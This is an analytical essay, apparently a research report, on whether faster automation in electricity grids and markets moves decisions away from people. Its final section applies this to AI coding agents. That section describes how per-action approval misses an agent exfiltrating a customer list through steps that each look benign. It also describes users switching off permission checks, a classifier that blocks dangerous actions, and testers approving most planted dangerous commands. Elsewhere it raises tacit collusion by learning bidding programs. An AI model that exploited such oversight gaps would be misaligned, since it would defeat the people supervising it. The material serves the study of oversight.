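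PJM's overall processing time fell by 60%, but PJM also doubled its staff. If the extra staff alone had halved the time, automation would account only for the further drop from 50% to 40% of the original time. Doubling staff rarely halves processing time, so automation's share may well be larger.

The backlog is a poor measure of either. It fell by 108 GW in 19 months, from 171 to 63 GW, but only about 44 GW of projects had finished their studies and received agreements. Developers had probably withdrawn most of the rest.

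PJM's planned AI tool would check applications for mistakes, such as missing evidence that a developer controls the site, too little land, or engineering drawings that don't match the form. Bielak expected it by January 2026. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and Duke Energy, a large utility, are having success with AI in parts of the connection process. This kind of check can delay an application or send it back, but it doesn't determine whether the grid has room for the plant. Engineers at PJM and the companies that own the lines review those results.

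### Faster simulations in the Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is developing a similar check for developers to use before they apply. The work is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal program launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. According to POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*, grid operators find 80% to 90% of applications deficient. DOE's AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, would help applicants find and correct the errors, which could let some studies start up to a year sooner. The developer would still decide what to submit.

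A more ambitious project, GridFM, would speed up the studies themselves. A conventional program solves the power flow equations from scratch for each scenario. GridFM learns from many solved examples and predicts the answer for a new scenario. Its developers at Brookhaven National Laboratory expect it to make these calculations about 100 times faster.

POWER Magazine describes a planning problem for the Texas grid with more than 1,000 possible connection points, 4,000 possible failures, and ten days of demand in five-minute steps:

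1,000 × 4,000 × 10 × 288 ≈ 11.5 billion simulations

The conventional method would take 20 years, which works out to about 18 simulations a second. The GridFM team expects to take two months. Brookhaven Lab has since received a three-year, $14.2 million award with the goal of simulating a billion scenarios in 24 hours. At that speed, the Texas problem would take less than two weeks.

Some AI developers make stronger claims about their own tools. Hendrik Hamann, who leads GridFM, said that simulations for connecting data centers now take minutes instead of months or years (Stony Brook University, *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*). The head of ThinkLabs AI reported a similar improvement from a pilot at the utility Southern California Edison (Microgrid Knowledge, *How Microgrid and DER Developers Can Collaborate with NVIDIA-Backed AI Company*, 2026).

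Planners also need to know how accurate the model is. A model that is right in 99.99% of cases would still get more than a million of the Texas simulations wrong, and the errors might fall in the unusual conditions that planners most want to find. As a precaution, planners could have the AI model pick out the riskiest cases and solve those with the conventional program. If the model picked out one case in a thousand, the conventional program could check them in about a week. But nobody would recheck the cases that the model had wrongly marked as safe.

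Developers also need to trust the results, because a study can leave them with a large bill for upgrades. Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* calls for automation that is transparent and replicable enough to give people confidence in the results. A conventional solver meets this standard fairly easily, since another engineer can run the same case. To check a learned model's results, the engineer would also need the same version of the model and some evidence that it is accurate on similar grids.

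Texas's work on AI for connections seems to be at an earlier stage than PJM's software. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed the opportunities and obstacles. According to Energy Central's *ERCOT launches grid transformation research initiative*, ERCOT's research program will develop and test tools, including machine learning for power-flow calculations, through pilots with utilities and universities. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December 2026 that ERCOT was working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning that could improve connection planning.

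DOE's overall target is to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by at least 10%, according to its *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy*. Faster simulations alone won't meet that target for grid connections, because line owners still have to agree on upgrades and build them, and developers have to decide whether to pay.

### Outage reviews in California

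The most advanced case of AI in routine use is at CAISO, the California grid operator, which also oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Companies that need to take plants or lines out of service for maintenance request these outages up to four months ahead. CAISO's reviewers make sure too much equipment won't be out at once. Day-ahead scheduling and five-minute dispatch then work with the equipment still in service.

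Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, describes the system. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built it with CAISO. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time, or between three and four minutes each. Several AI agents now share parts of this work:

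- One reviews the next day's outages every night, compares them with past ones and flags anything unusual.
- Another answers questions about operating procedures and past data, with citations.
- A third monitors critical outages and alerts staff if conditions change.

Other agents combine these functions and can start when a particular event occurs. All of the agents give recommendations to reviewers, who see the evidence behind each one and make the final decision.

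The nightly analysis covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, less than a second per request. Looking up a procedure or a diagram takes seconds instead of minutes. Khuhro doesn't report how many of the 40 hours reviewers still spend, how often they overrule the agents, or how many problems the agents miss. Without those figures, we can't tell how much work has moved from people to AI.

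When CAISO and OATI presented the system at an engineering conference in 2026, someone asked how to test for missed problems. The panel recommended comparing AI with older methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defense. Reviewers who read only the flagged requests won't catch a dangerous one that the agents passed, but reading every request as carefully as before won't save much time. CAISO could estimate how often the agents miss problems by having reviewers examine a random sample of unflagged requests without seeing the AI's analysis.

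CAISO is also testing AI forecasts of how much spare capacity each area in the West will have. It is comparing them with conventional forecasts before drawing any conclusions.

### Assistants and simulated grids

AI tools are getting closer to the control room, but most interpret information instead of operating equipment. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, has developed an assistant that helps operators decide which alarms to deal with first, since a fault can set off many at once. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes it as running on a local AI model, so the data need not leave the site. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes a later step that would connect a language model to a fully automated digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid.

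Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the Genesis Mission also funds tools to support operators in real time. One of the mission's projects, listed in NLR's *Genesis Mission*, would use real-time AI to help Alaskan utilities.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have designed agents that would follow an operator's reasoning step by step. According to Khuhro, such an agent would look for overloaded lines and abnormal voltages, identify where power could flow instead, and check what the generators can do. It would then use a conventional program to test whether its proposed action would still be safe if equipment failed.

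The laboratory also found that language models refer to types of data that don't exist, fail to follow instructions and write queries in the wrong computer language. The final test with a conventional program would catch many bad proposals, but it can't correct bad data. Suppose a line tripped ten minutes ago and the agent's data still show it in service. The conventional program would use the same data and might approve an action that overloads another line.

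Other researchers have let AI operate simulated grids without a person approving each action. The best-known tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, organized by the French grid operator, RTE. In the 2020 competition, which more than 300 people entered, agents had to keep a network running as lines failed and renewable output changed. A run ended early if the network collapsed. The organizers described one performance by the best agent as superhuman. Simulators let agents learn from thousands of blackouts, while a real grid operator can't allow even one for practice. But the real grid will at some point do something the simulator didn't include.

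EPRI has built a test for language models from questions by 94 experts in 35 areas of power engineering. It includes open-ended questions and repeats them to see whether a model's answers are consistent. The test measures knowledge of the industry, which an operator's assistant needs, but not whether the assistant would notice that its data were out of date.

### Checking what the AI did

Regulators are still finding out where utilities use AI. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry and gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The commission plans to judge those policies against common standards for managing AI.

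The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. An ordinary dispatch program arguably fits that definition, so a utility could list many systems without using learned models for much of its work. The commission will need to ask what each system is allowed to do.

Keeping records may be the harder problem. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quoted an expert who thought most utilities would be unable to work out afterward what an AI system had read and done, and why. This was one person's judgment, but it points to a weakness in relying on human approval. A reviewer's signature shows who accepted a recommendation, but to learn why a recommendation was wrong, investigators would also need the data, the model version and the steps the model took.

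In North America, NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards already affect how companies build these tools. According to Khuhro, the Pacific Northwest researchers pointed to ways to run control-room applications in the cloud and still comply with the standards. But the standards cover security, so an AI tool that meets them can still give bad advice.

The EU AI Act deals with human control more directly. It classifies AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, and requires that people be able to oversee such a system, disregard its output and stop it. These requirements were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. A program that checks connection applications for errors would probably not count as a safety component, even though its mistakes could delay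 a power plant. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot argues that EU law increasingly settles who is responsible for an automated decision, but that the responsible organization often lacks the evidence to explain the decision.

*AI Reg Lab* (2026), from the British energy regulator Ofgem, examined a less visible risk in a pilot where generative AI would organize an energy company's old equipment records and fill in gaps, partly with synthetic data. An engineer might later make a careful decision about a power line without knowing that AI had estimated one of the figures.

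### How far the decisions have moved

AI has advanced furthest in preparing slow decisions. At CAISO, it does a first review of outage requests, and at PJM, it is intended to find errors in applications. People still approve the outages and review the connection studies. Most of PJM's measured time savings came from conventional software, while the largest claimed speedups from AI are for simulations that inform planners' decisions.

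People may decide less than their formal approval suggests. A reviewer who accepts nearly every AI recommendation without checking it has given up much of the decision, and CAISO's published results don't show whether this is happening.

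## Does faster control steadily move decisions away from people?

Whether people are losing control of the grid depends partly on which kinds of control we count. British engineers no longer choose each battery themselves, but PJM's dispatchers still approve dispatch solutions years after PJM planned to automate that step.

### Three measures of human control

The thesis to test is that people lose control of each layer as it gets faster, and don't get it back. We can measure control in three ways:

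- the share of individual decisions that people make, such as which battery to use in the next five minutes
- people's authority to set goals and limits, such as how much power a line may carry
- their practical ability to stop or reverse an action, which takes time, information and skill as well as permission

If the thesis is right, all three should decline whenever a layer speeds up. The thesis is wrong if people keep or gain authority as control gets faster, or if they regularly take decisions back. It is also wrong about the pace if the changes come in a few big jumps separated by long stable periods.

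The cases so far give mixed results:

- Batteries that respond within a second took no decisions from people, and engineers still choose the response curve, but nobody can step in before the response begins.
- AGC took over nearly all routine frequency corrections, while people kept the power to choose its settings and add manual adjustments.
- PJM's dispatchers still choose among solutions, adjust the inputs and can leave the old instructions in force.
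- In Texas, dispatch solutions take effect without approval, but people decide how much reserves are worth and can start an extra run.
- British engineers gave up choosing individual batteries, kept the decision about how much power to request, and went back to the old system for over three weeks when the new one failed.
- California's outage reviewers still make the final decisions, though AI now does a first review and nobody has published how often the reviewers overrule it.
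- The merged controller that Dall'Anese and colleagues simulated would remove the schedule that a dispatcher can check, leaving people to set costs, limits and gains.

In several of these cases, people came to make a smaller share of individual decisions. None clearly shows people losing authority over goals and limits, and their ability to stop an action varies widely. These cases mostly concern grid operators, but the companies that sell power have also automated their decisions, and Australia has unusually good data on this.

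### Automated bidding in Australia

Owners of Australian generators and batteries submit bids to the market operator, AEMO, for every five-minute interval. Each bid divides a plant's capacity among ten prices. Owners can change a bid, or "rebid", until just before the interval starts, and the dispatch program uses only the last version.

Rebids rose from 5.4 million in 2020 to 73 million in 2025, or about 139 a minute, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026). The main cause was auto-bidding, in which an algorithm decides whether to bid, when, at what price or for how much capacity, with little or no human involvement. The regulator wrote in its *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) that auto-bidding now produces the vast majority of rebids from batteries and renewable plants.

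Battery owners have more reasons to rebid than the owners of most power plants. Suppose a 100 MW battery holds 50 MWh. After five minutes at full power it has about 42 MWh left, and the owner may want a higher price for the rest. The battery can also charge or sell frequency services, and the best choice changes with the price forecast. Currently Speaking's *Bidding algorithms* explains that an auto-bidder can monitor the market, estimate when electricity will be most valuable, and turn the resulting strategy into bids. A trader could do this for one battery a few times a day, but not for each of the day's 288 five-minute intervals.

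Most of the 73 million decisions are new, so people did not lose them. Suppose a trader and a program each changed a battery's bid 20 times a day, and the program now changes it 980 times a day. The trader's share of the decisions has fallen from 50% to 2%, even though the trader makes as many as before.

Many rebids also change very little. Batteries often submit several for the same interval, and each one replaces the last. Modo Energy (2025) found that rebidding more often did not help batteries capture more revenue, but rebids close to dispatch were essential. It counted 30,000 energy bids a day in 2025, up from 5,000 in 2021. AER's total works out higher, at 200,000 a day, probably because it includes frequency services, where the increase was particularly sharp.

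A few rebids can affect prices more than millions of others. Between May and August 2024, coal plants' rebids for commercial reasons drove up prices, and in May these rebids helped trigger a week of capped prices in New South Wales.

Companies in the market say people still set the strategy. Fluence, which sells bidding software, told the regulator in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) that a human trader often changes a setting and the algorithm then carries out the rebid. Neoen, a battery owner, wrote in its submission of the same title (2026) that many bids combine automatic and human input, so labeling each bid as one or the other could mislead. Both companies were arguing against a new reporting requirement, but other evidence partly supports them. Modo Energy found that batteries with the same auto-bidder could earn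 very different amounts. When supply was tight in New South Wales in 2025, batteries whose owners also had other plants offered less capacity at low prices than independently owned batteries did, as we would expect if owners' interests still shape the bids.

Software that learns could weaken this authority. Suppose two batteries both offer power at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it sells more until the other responds. When bids can change every five minutes, the response comes so soon that undercutting gains little. Two learning programs could each discover this and keep prices high, although their owners never agreed to it and may not even know. The risk is greater if several owners use the same vendor's program. *AI and energy*, by AEMC, which writes the market's rules, examines this danger and recommends publishing only the information that companies need to bid efficiently,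 because programs could use the rest to predict their rivals' prices.

Neither AEMC's staff nor AER reported a proven case of such collusion, and AER found no sign of sustained market power across the market. In its consultation paper, AER (2026), the regulator distinguished ordinary auto-bidding, which follows rules that someone wrote, from AI that infers how to bid. It knew of some complex AI in existing bidding tools and expected more. So far, automated bidding has clearly reduced the share of individual decisions that people make, but there is only weak evidence that it has reduced their authority over goals.

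### Why taking over gets harder

An owner can switch off an auto-bidder, and a dispatcher can override a dispatch solution, but they may not do it well. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation takes away the practice people need for when they have to take over.

Bainbridge, a psychologist, began with manual skill. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target, much like the controller that corrects too fast in the two-loop example. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated process may be inexperienced again. People also remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by running it. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of automated plants depended on former manual operators,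 whose successors would never have that experience.

An operator taking over control also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine doesn't have that time.

Monitoring the machine is no easier. Experiments on attention had shown that even motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, which is roughly what PJM's dispatchers do. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it is too big to control.

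Bainbridge concluded that operators may need the most training for the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge saw no role for people and said engineers should provide a reliable automatic response, or not build the process if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

Bainbridge's paper is the best argument that people can lose control while keeping all their formal authority. But it is short, based mainly on process plants and aircraft, and has no measurements of how grid operators' skills change. Bainbridge also noted that frequent alarms give operators practice, so a dispatcher who corrects the forecast every day should be better prepared than one who steps in once a year.

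Two Australian failures show that a takeover needs more than legal authority. On January 24, 2021, AEMO went about 55 minutes without the data system it uses to monitor and operate the national grid, according to AEMO (2021). It kept its legal powers, but its staff had much less information to guide their use.

In the other case, on August 19, 2025, a company that forecasts the output of wind and solar farms updated its software. WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (2025) reported that the update wrongly set the forecasts for 34 plants to zero between 11:45 and 12:15. The dispatch program used these forecasts, and the grid ended up with about 1,550 MW too much generation. Frequency left its normal band at 11:52 and peaked at 50.21 Hz at 12:06. The company then withdrew its forecasts, and AEMO's own forecasting system took over (WattClarity, 2025). This fixed the problem for all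 34 plants, but it depended on the company noticing the error and on a second automatic system being ready.

### Nine days without a normal market

Australian grid operators have strong legal powers to override the market. The AEMO manager in charge of the shift can suspend or resume the market, according to *Market Suspension and Systems Failure* (AEMO, 2023). The rules limit this power. For example, the manager cannot suspend the market just because the price has reached the legal maximum. AEMO can also direct individual plants to run and, as a last resort, order cuts in supply to customers.

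AEMO used most of these powers in June 2022, during the events described in its *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022). Fuel was expensive, many plants were out of service, wind and solar output was low, and winter demand was high. After a week of very high prices, the rules imposed a cap of 300 Australian dollars per MWh. Some plants cost more than that to run, and their owners offered less power. AEMO forecast that supply could fall short by up to a third of peak winter demand.

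Staff began ordering plants to make capacity available, and by June 14 these orders covered almost 5,000 MW. In Queensland and New South Wales, they affected 4,700 MW, compared with average June demand of about 15,000 MW. Each order added constraints to the dispatch program. Eventually these constraints conflicted so often that the program could not calculate valid prices. Its forecasts also became unreliable because staff could not enter all of the orders far enough ahead. That made more orders necessary. On June 15, AEMO suspended the market in every region.

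The suspension lasted nine days, and for almost eight of them prices came from a schedule published in advance. AEMO's staff planned which plants had to be available over the next 24 hours, called on emergency reserves three times, and avoided cutting off customers against their will. Between June 10 and 24, they issued 483 notices related to their orders.

This is strong evidence against the thesis, because people took back a large part of the job from an automated market, but they took back only the slow part. The dispatch program still set outputs within the constraints staff gave it, and automatic controls still managed frequency. In one close call before the suspension, the flow on the line between Queensland and New South Wales stayed above its secure limit for about an hour because the plants AEMO had ordered to help took time to raise their output.

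The crisis began with fuel costs, outages and a price cap, not with fast control. It is therefore evidence about whether people can take over, but not about whether faster control makes takeovers more likely. Afterward, AEMO advised companies to keep training their operators for rare events such as suspensions, which fits Bainbridge's argument.

Staff were also careful in returning to automation. They ran the normal pricing calculation in parallel for 24 hours, then used its prices for more than a day before lifting the suspension. Even so, a software fault initially caused prices of zero to be published for all frequency services.

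Smaller interventions have continued. In August 2025, AEMO ordered a hydro unit to support the grid in New South Wales after problems at two coal plants, according to AEMO's *Directions to NSW and VIC Generators*. In November 2025, the 250 MW Torrens Island battery in South Australia became the first battery that AEMO directed because demand was too low, which a battery can help with by charging. In March 2026, AEMO took over the same battery's schedule for seven hours, according to Energy-Storage.news' *AGL’s Torrens Island BESS in South Australia*. AEMO suspended the market again that month, according to WattClarity's *Managing bids during the market suspension on 23 March 2026*.

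A battery that can switch between charging and discharging in a fraction of a second may still follow a person's instructions for hours. People can override a fast device by telling it what to do over the next few hours, but they can't spot and stop a single bad response in time.

### New slow decisions

Fast equipment has given people new decisions to make. People had to write the rules for Australia's one-second frequency market and Britain's Dynamic Containment, and people now argue about how much of these services to buy.

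Bidding algorithms also need rules. In its March 2026 consultation paper, the AER proposed that companies certify, test and keep records of each bidding model, recertify it after any important change, and be able to suspend it at any time. It also considered adding the letters "AB" to the reason companies give for each automated rebid. Fluence replied that many companies would put the label on everything.

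In an August bulletin, the AER set out what it expects for now. Owners are responsible for every bid, whoever wrote the software, and the vendor may also be liable. The AER considers bids riskier if they go straight to AEMO and the owner cannot check or change them. It will accept automatic logs as a record, provided they show the inputs, logic and result of each decision.

The bulletin is not legally binding. The binding guideline was due in September 2026, but the AER postponed it because AEMO wanted to pause a related reform. The rules for the market's software have already taken most of a year, though the software can change in an afternoon.

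People can't review each of these decisions. Reading a year's rebids at one second each would take about 20,000 hours, a year of full-time work for eleven people. AER calls the volume of data a significant challenge and is investing in better analysis. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reported that AEMC's staff thought monitoring the algorithms would likely be prohibitively expensive. Regulators will probably have to use software to find the rebids worth reading, as California's outage reviewers now do with maintenance requests.

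Some slow decisions come from experience with the grid as a whole. AEMO regularly reviews major risks, and after the events of June 2022, it said it would consider them when it planned its next review. Its *2026 GPSRR* (2026) concentrated on four risks, including voltage control and the connection of very large customers.

These tasks are evidence against the claim that people are losing authority over goals and limits. But the people gaining authority are often different from those who used to make individual decisions. A trader who used to set a battery's bids may now have less to do, while a regulator, a software engineer and a lawyer have more to do, and each of their choices affects more plants.

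### Why new layers may replace merged ones

Layers may also persist for a technical reason. It is hard to build one device that is both very fast and very accurate. For example, suppose measuring frequency over a single cycle gives a random error of about 0.04 Hz. Averaging 25 cycles cuts this to 0.008 Hz, because independent random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements. But the average takes half a second and describes the grid as it was a quarter of a second earlier. If frequency is falling by 0.25 Hz per second, the average will be about 0.06 Hz too high.

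| Measurement | Random error | Error from delay, steady frequency | Error from delay, frequency falling by 0.25 Hz per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle (0.02 seconds) | 0.04 Hz | None | 0.0025 Hz |
| 25 cycles (0.5 seconds) | 0.008 Hz | None | 0.0625 Hz |

The short measurement is better during a fault and the long one at other times. A better filter could improve both but would still have to balance noise against delay. A grid can instead use a quick, rough response to stop the fall and a slower, more precise one to correct what remains.

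*Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira et al., 2019) makes this kind of argument about how people control their movements. A cyclist on a rough trail handles the bumps with reflexes, which are fast but crude, and the bends with planning, which is slow but accurate. If the two are different enough, together they can do what neither could do alone. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) proposes a mathematical framework for control systems whose layers run at different rates.

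If this is right, merging two layers may create a need for another one. The controller that estimates disturbances, for instance, still needs AGC behind it. Large batteries have a central controller that divides the work among their inverters, a layer that a single steam turbine does not need. Auto-bidders have added a layer to the market. The trader sets a strategy, the auto-bidder turns it into bids every few minutes, and the dispatch program turns the bids into instructions.

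The argument explains why slow layers survive but not why people should run them, since a computer can also spend an hour on a careful calculation. People keep the slowest layers partly because the decisions made there involve value judgments, such as how much to pay to avoid a blackout, and partly because the law assigns those decisions to them.

### Five seconds on the stock market

Stock markets have also become too fast for people to supervise each trade, and there have been attempts to slow them down somewhat. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, one fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Buyers were disappearing, and by 2:45:28 orders to buy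 a popular fund that tracks the same index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and prices began to recover. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling while prices rose, until 2:51.

CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, said the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but an advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause had worked well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported the committee's warning that a five-second pause could be too short after major news.

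A machine halted trading at 2:45:28, applying conditions that people had chosen in advance. It acted faster than anyone could have picked up a telephone. Five seconds is too little time to work out why prices are falling, but long enough to notice that the fall has stopped.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) proposed a more permanent change. Stock exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news changes the value of a share, the fastest trader can buy at the old price before the seller can withdraw the offer. Fast traders also have frequent opportunities to profit because the prices of related investments, which normally move together, stop doing so over very short periods. Traders therefore spend heavily on tiny gains in speed. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private cable built in 2010 for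 $300 million.

Under the proposal, an exchange would collect orders for a short time and then match them all at a single price. The 2013 version suggested an interval of one second, for example, and the version that Budish and colleagues published in 2015 suggested a tenth of a second. In a continuous market, a trader who is a millisecond faster than everyone else wins every race. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, that advantage matters only if news arrives in the one millisecond when the fast trader can still get an order in and the others can't, which happens about 1% of the time. Otherwise, traders have to compete on price.

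In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that such auctions should also make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be available to trade against. They pointed out that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast.

A tenth of a second is still far too short for a person to decide anything. The auctions would give computers time to process the same information and remove most of the reward for being first.

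### What slowness costs

Electricity markets already process bids in batches. In Australia, all bids for a five-minute interval compete in one calculation, so a company gains nothing by bidding a millisecond before another. Companies still profit from bidding late, because they know more about the next interval just before it begins.

Australia could bring back more delay by making owners fix their bids earlier, but the bids would be less accurate. Suppose a 100 MW battery has 10 MWh left, enough for six minutes at full power. If its owner had to fix the bids 15 minutes ahead, the dispatch program might schedule it to supply 25 MWh over that time. Other plants would have to make up the missing 15 MWh at short notice. Limiting the number of rebids would probably do less harm, as long as owners could still make late ones, since Modo Energy found no benefit from frequent rebidding as such. The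 AER has asked companies how to reduce the number of rebids but has not chosen a method.

Certifying algorithms would slow down software updates. If a rule had required vendors to test each update, they might have caught the one that set 34 forecasts to zero. The rule could also delay repairs to a faulty program, unless companies could immediately suspend the program or return to an older version.

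Pausing a system does little harm when nobody needs it, but a power grid can pause only its market. Customers keep using electricity during a suspension, so automatic controls have to keep working and somebody has to plan the supply. According to its *Guide to Market Suspension in the NEM*, AEMO gives companies at least two hours' notice before it restarts the market after a total blackout, and at least 30 minutes after a failure of the dispatch process.

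Keeping people in the fast layers of control is the most expensive option, because they may have to pass over cheap batteries, as British engineers did. Rules can slow decisions down again at a lower cost if they apply to choosing goals, approving software and responding to emergencies, and leave routine instructions to machines.

### Steady, stepwise or reversible?

People's share of individual decisions has mostly fallen in steps, as it did with AGC and Britain's dispatch software. Between steps, the division of work can stay the same for years, as it has at PJM. Australian rebidding may look more gradual because hundreds of plants adopted auto-bidders at different times.

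People have reversed these steps, but so far only for short periods. British engineers went back to their old system for 24 days, and AEMO suspended the market for nine days. Both returned to automation once they had fixed the immediate problem. A permanent return to manual work would become harder as more batteries connect, because each one adds instructions that somebody would have to write.

People's authority over goals and limits has not declined in the same way. They now set rules for services and software that did not exist 20 years ago, although fewer of the people setting them work in control rooms. This could change if companies let learning programs choose their own pricing strategies, and regulators would have trouble detecting that among 73 million rebids.

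People's ability to stop or reverse an action depends mainly on how much time they have. They can still override a battery's schedule for several hours or suspend a market, and they have done both recently. They can't intervene in the first second after a fault, and never could. When they have about five minutes, their ability depends on practice, good data and a working backup, and it can decline without any change in the law. Bainbridge's argument applies best here, but grid operators publish almost nothing that would show whether their staff are losing the skills to intervene, or how quickly.

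The thesis is therefore wrong as stated. Faster control has repeatedly moved routine decisions to machines, usually permanently, but it has not steadily reduced people's authority to decide what the machines are for.

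## What does the grid's experience predict for AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as run a program, edit a file or send a message. People supervise agents on several timescales, as they do power plants, so the grid's history suggests which decisions people will stop making one at a time. Coding agents offer the best test so far, because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published data on how often programmers approve its agent's actions and how often they interrupt it.

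### Four layers of AI work

Like the grid's layers, each layer of AI work takes its targets from a slower one. The time scales below are approximate.

| Layer | Time scale | What it settles | Closest grid equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | Seconds | The next command, file edit or message | An instruction to one power plant |
| Whole tasks | Under a minute to weeks | The result to aim for and the plan for reaching it | A complete dispatch solution |
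| Deployment rules | Days to months | Which tools and data an agent can use, and which actions need approval | Line limits, reserve targets and operating rules |
| Training and design | Weeks to years | What the model can do and how it tends to behave | Planning and building the grid |

Beneath all four, the model generates text a few characters at a time. Nobody approves those steps, just as nobody controls the grid in the first second after a fault.

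The AI layers overlap more than the grid's do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median is about 45 seconds, so a whole task can finish in the time it takes to read a few approval prompts. But the longest stretches are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

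Some agents now run for days or weeks, and OpenAI has found that checking their actions one by one is no longer enough. For example, an agent might open a customer list, compress a file and upload a file. A reviewer could reasonably approve each step and still miss that the agent has published the customer list.

### Four predictions

| Prediction | Grid experience behind it | What would count against it |
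|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action gives way to limits and monitoring | British engineers set a zone's total, and software instructs the batteries | Experienced users keep approving every action, or stop without limiting or watching the agent |
| Approval survives in form while the time for each decision shrinks | PJM's dispatchers have about two minutes to review a set of solutions | Reviewers keep catching errors as prompts multiply, or companies drop approval altogether |
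| The change comes first where delay has a visible price | Skipping cheap batteries had a cost that people could calculate and publish | People first hand over work in which delay costs little |
| People keep the slow layers only where machines can't do the work or rules reserve it | Britain's regulator has to approve a lower minimum for inertia | People go on doing slow work that AI could do, though no rule requires it |

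Most of the evidence on agents is older than these predictions, so a match is weaker support than a successful forecast would be.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's study used software to analyze millions of interactions without staff reading them. To see how supervision changes with experience, it looked at people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%.

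Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concluded that these experienced users had switched from approving the agent's actions to monitoring them.

The grid would lead us to expect this, but the evidence has gaps. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users may not have changed the setting yet. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users probably differed from the others from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more correction.

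Users' reasons for interrupting agents raise another doubt about whether they would notice a dangerous command, because many users were steering the work toward what they wanted. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

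Later data from the same company show that some people stopped approving actions without putting much in place of approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules, such as permission to run any Python program, were broad enough to allow almost anything. British engineers still set a total for each zone, whereas a programmer can remove nearly every limit with one setting.

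Anthropic responded by having a machine approve the actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI system, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans.

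So people did stop approving each action, but not quite in the way the grid's experience suggests. Anthropic kept the approval step and had a second program do it instead of a person, whereas Texas did not add a program to judge every dispatch instruction.

### What reviewers caught

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. To measure the effect, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to the classifier. The published totals are enough to calculate how often both the tester and the classifier caught the command, only the tester did, only the classifier did, or neither did.

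| | Tester approved | Tester blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. Together they would have caught 943, so adding human review to the classifier would have stopped only six more dangerous commands out of more than a thousand.

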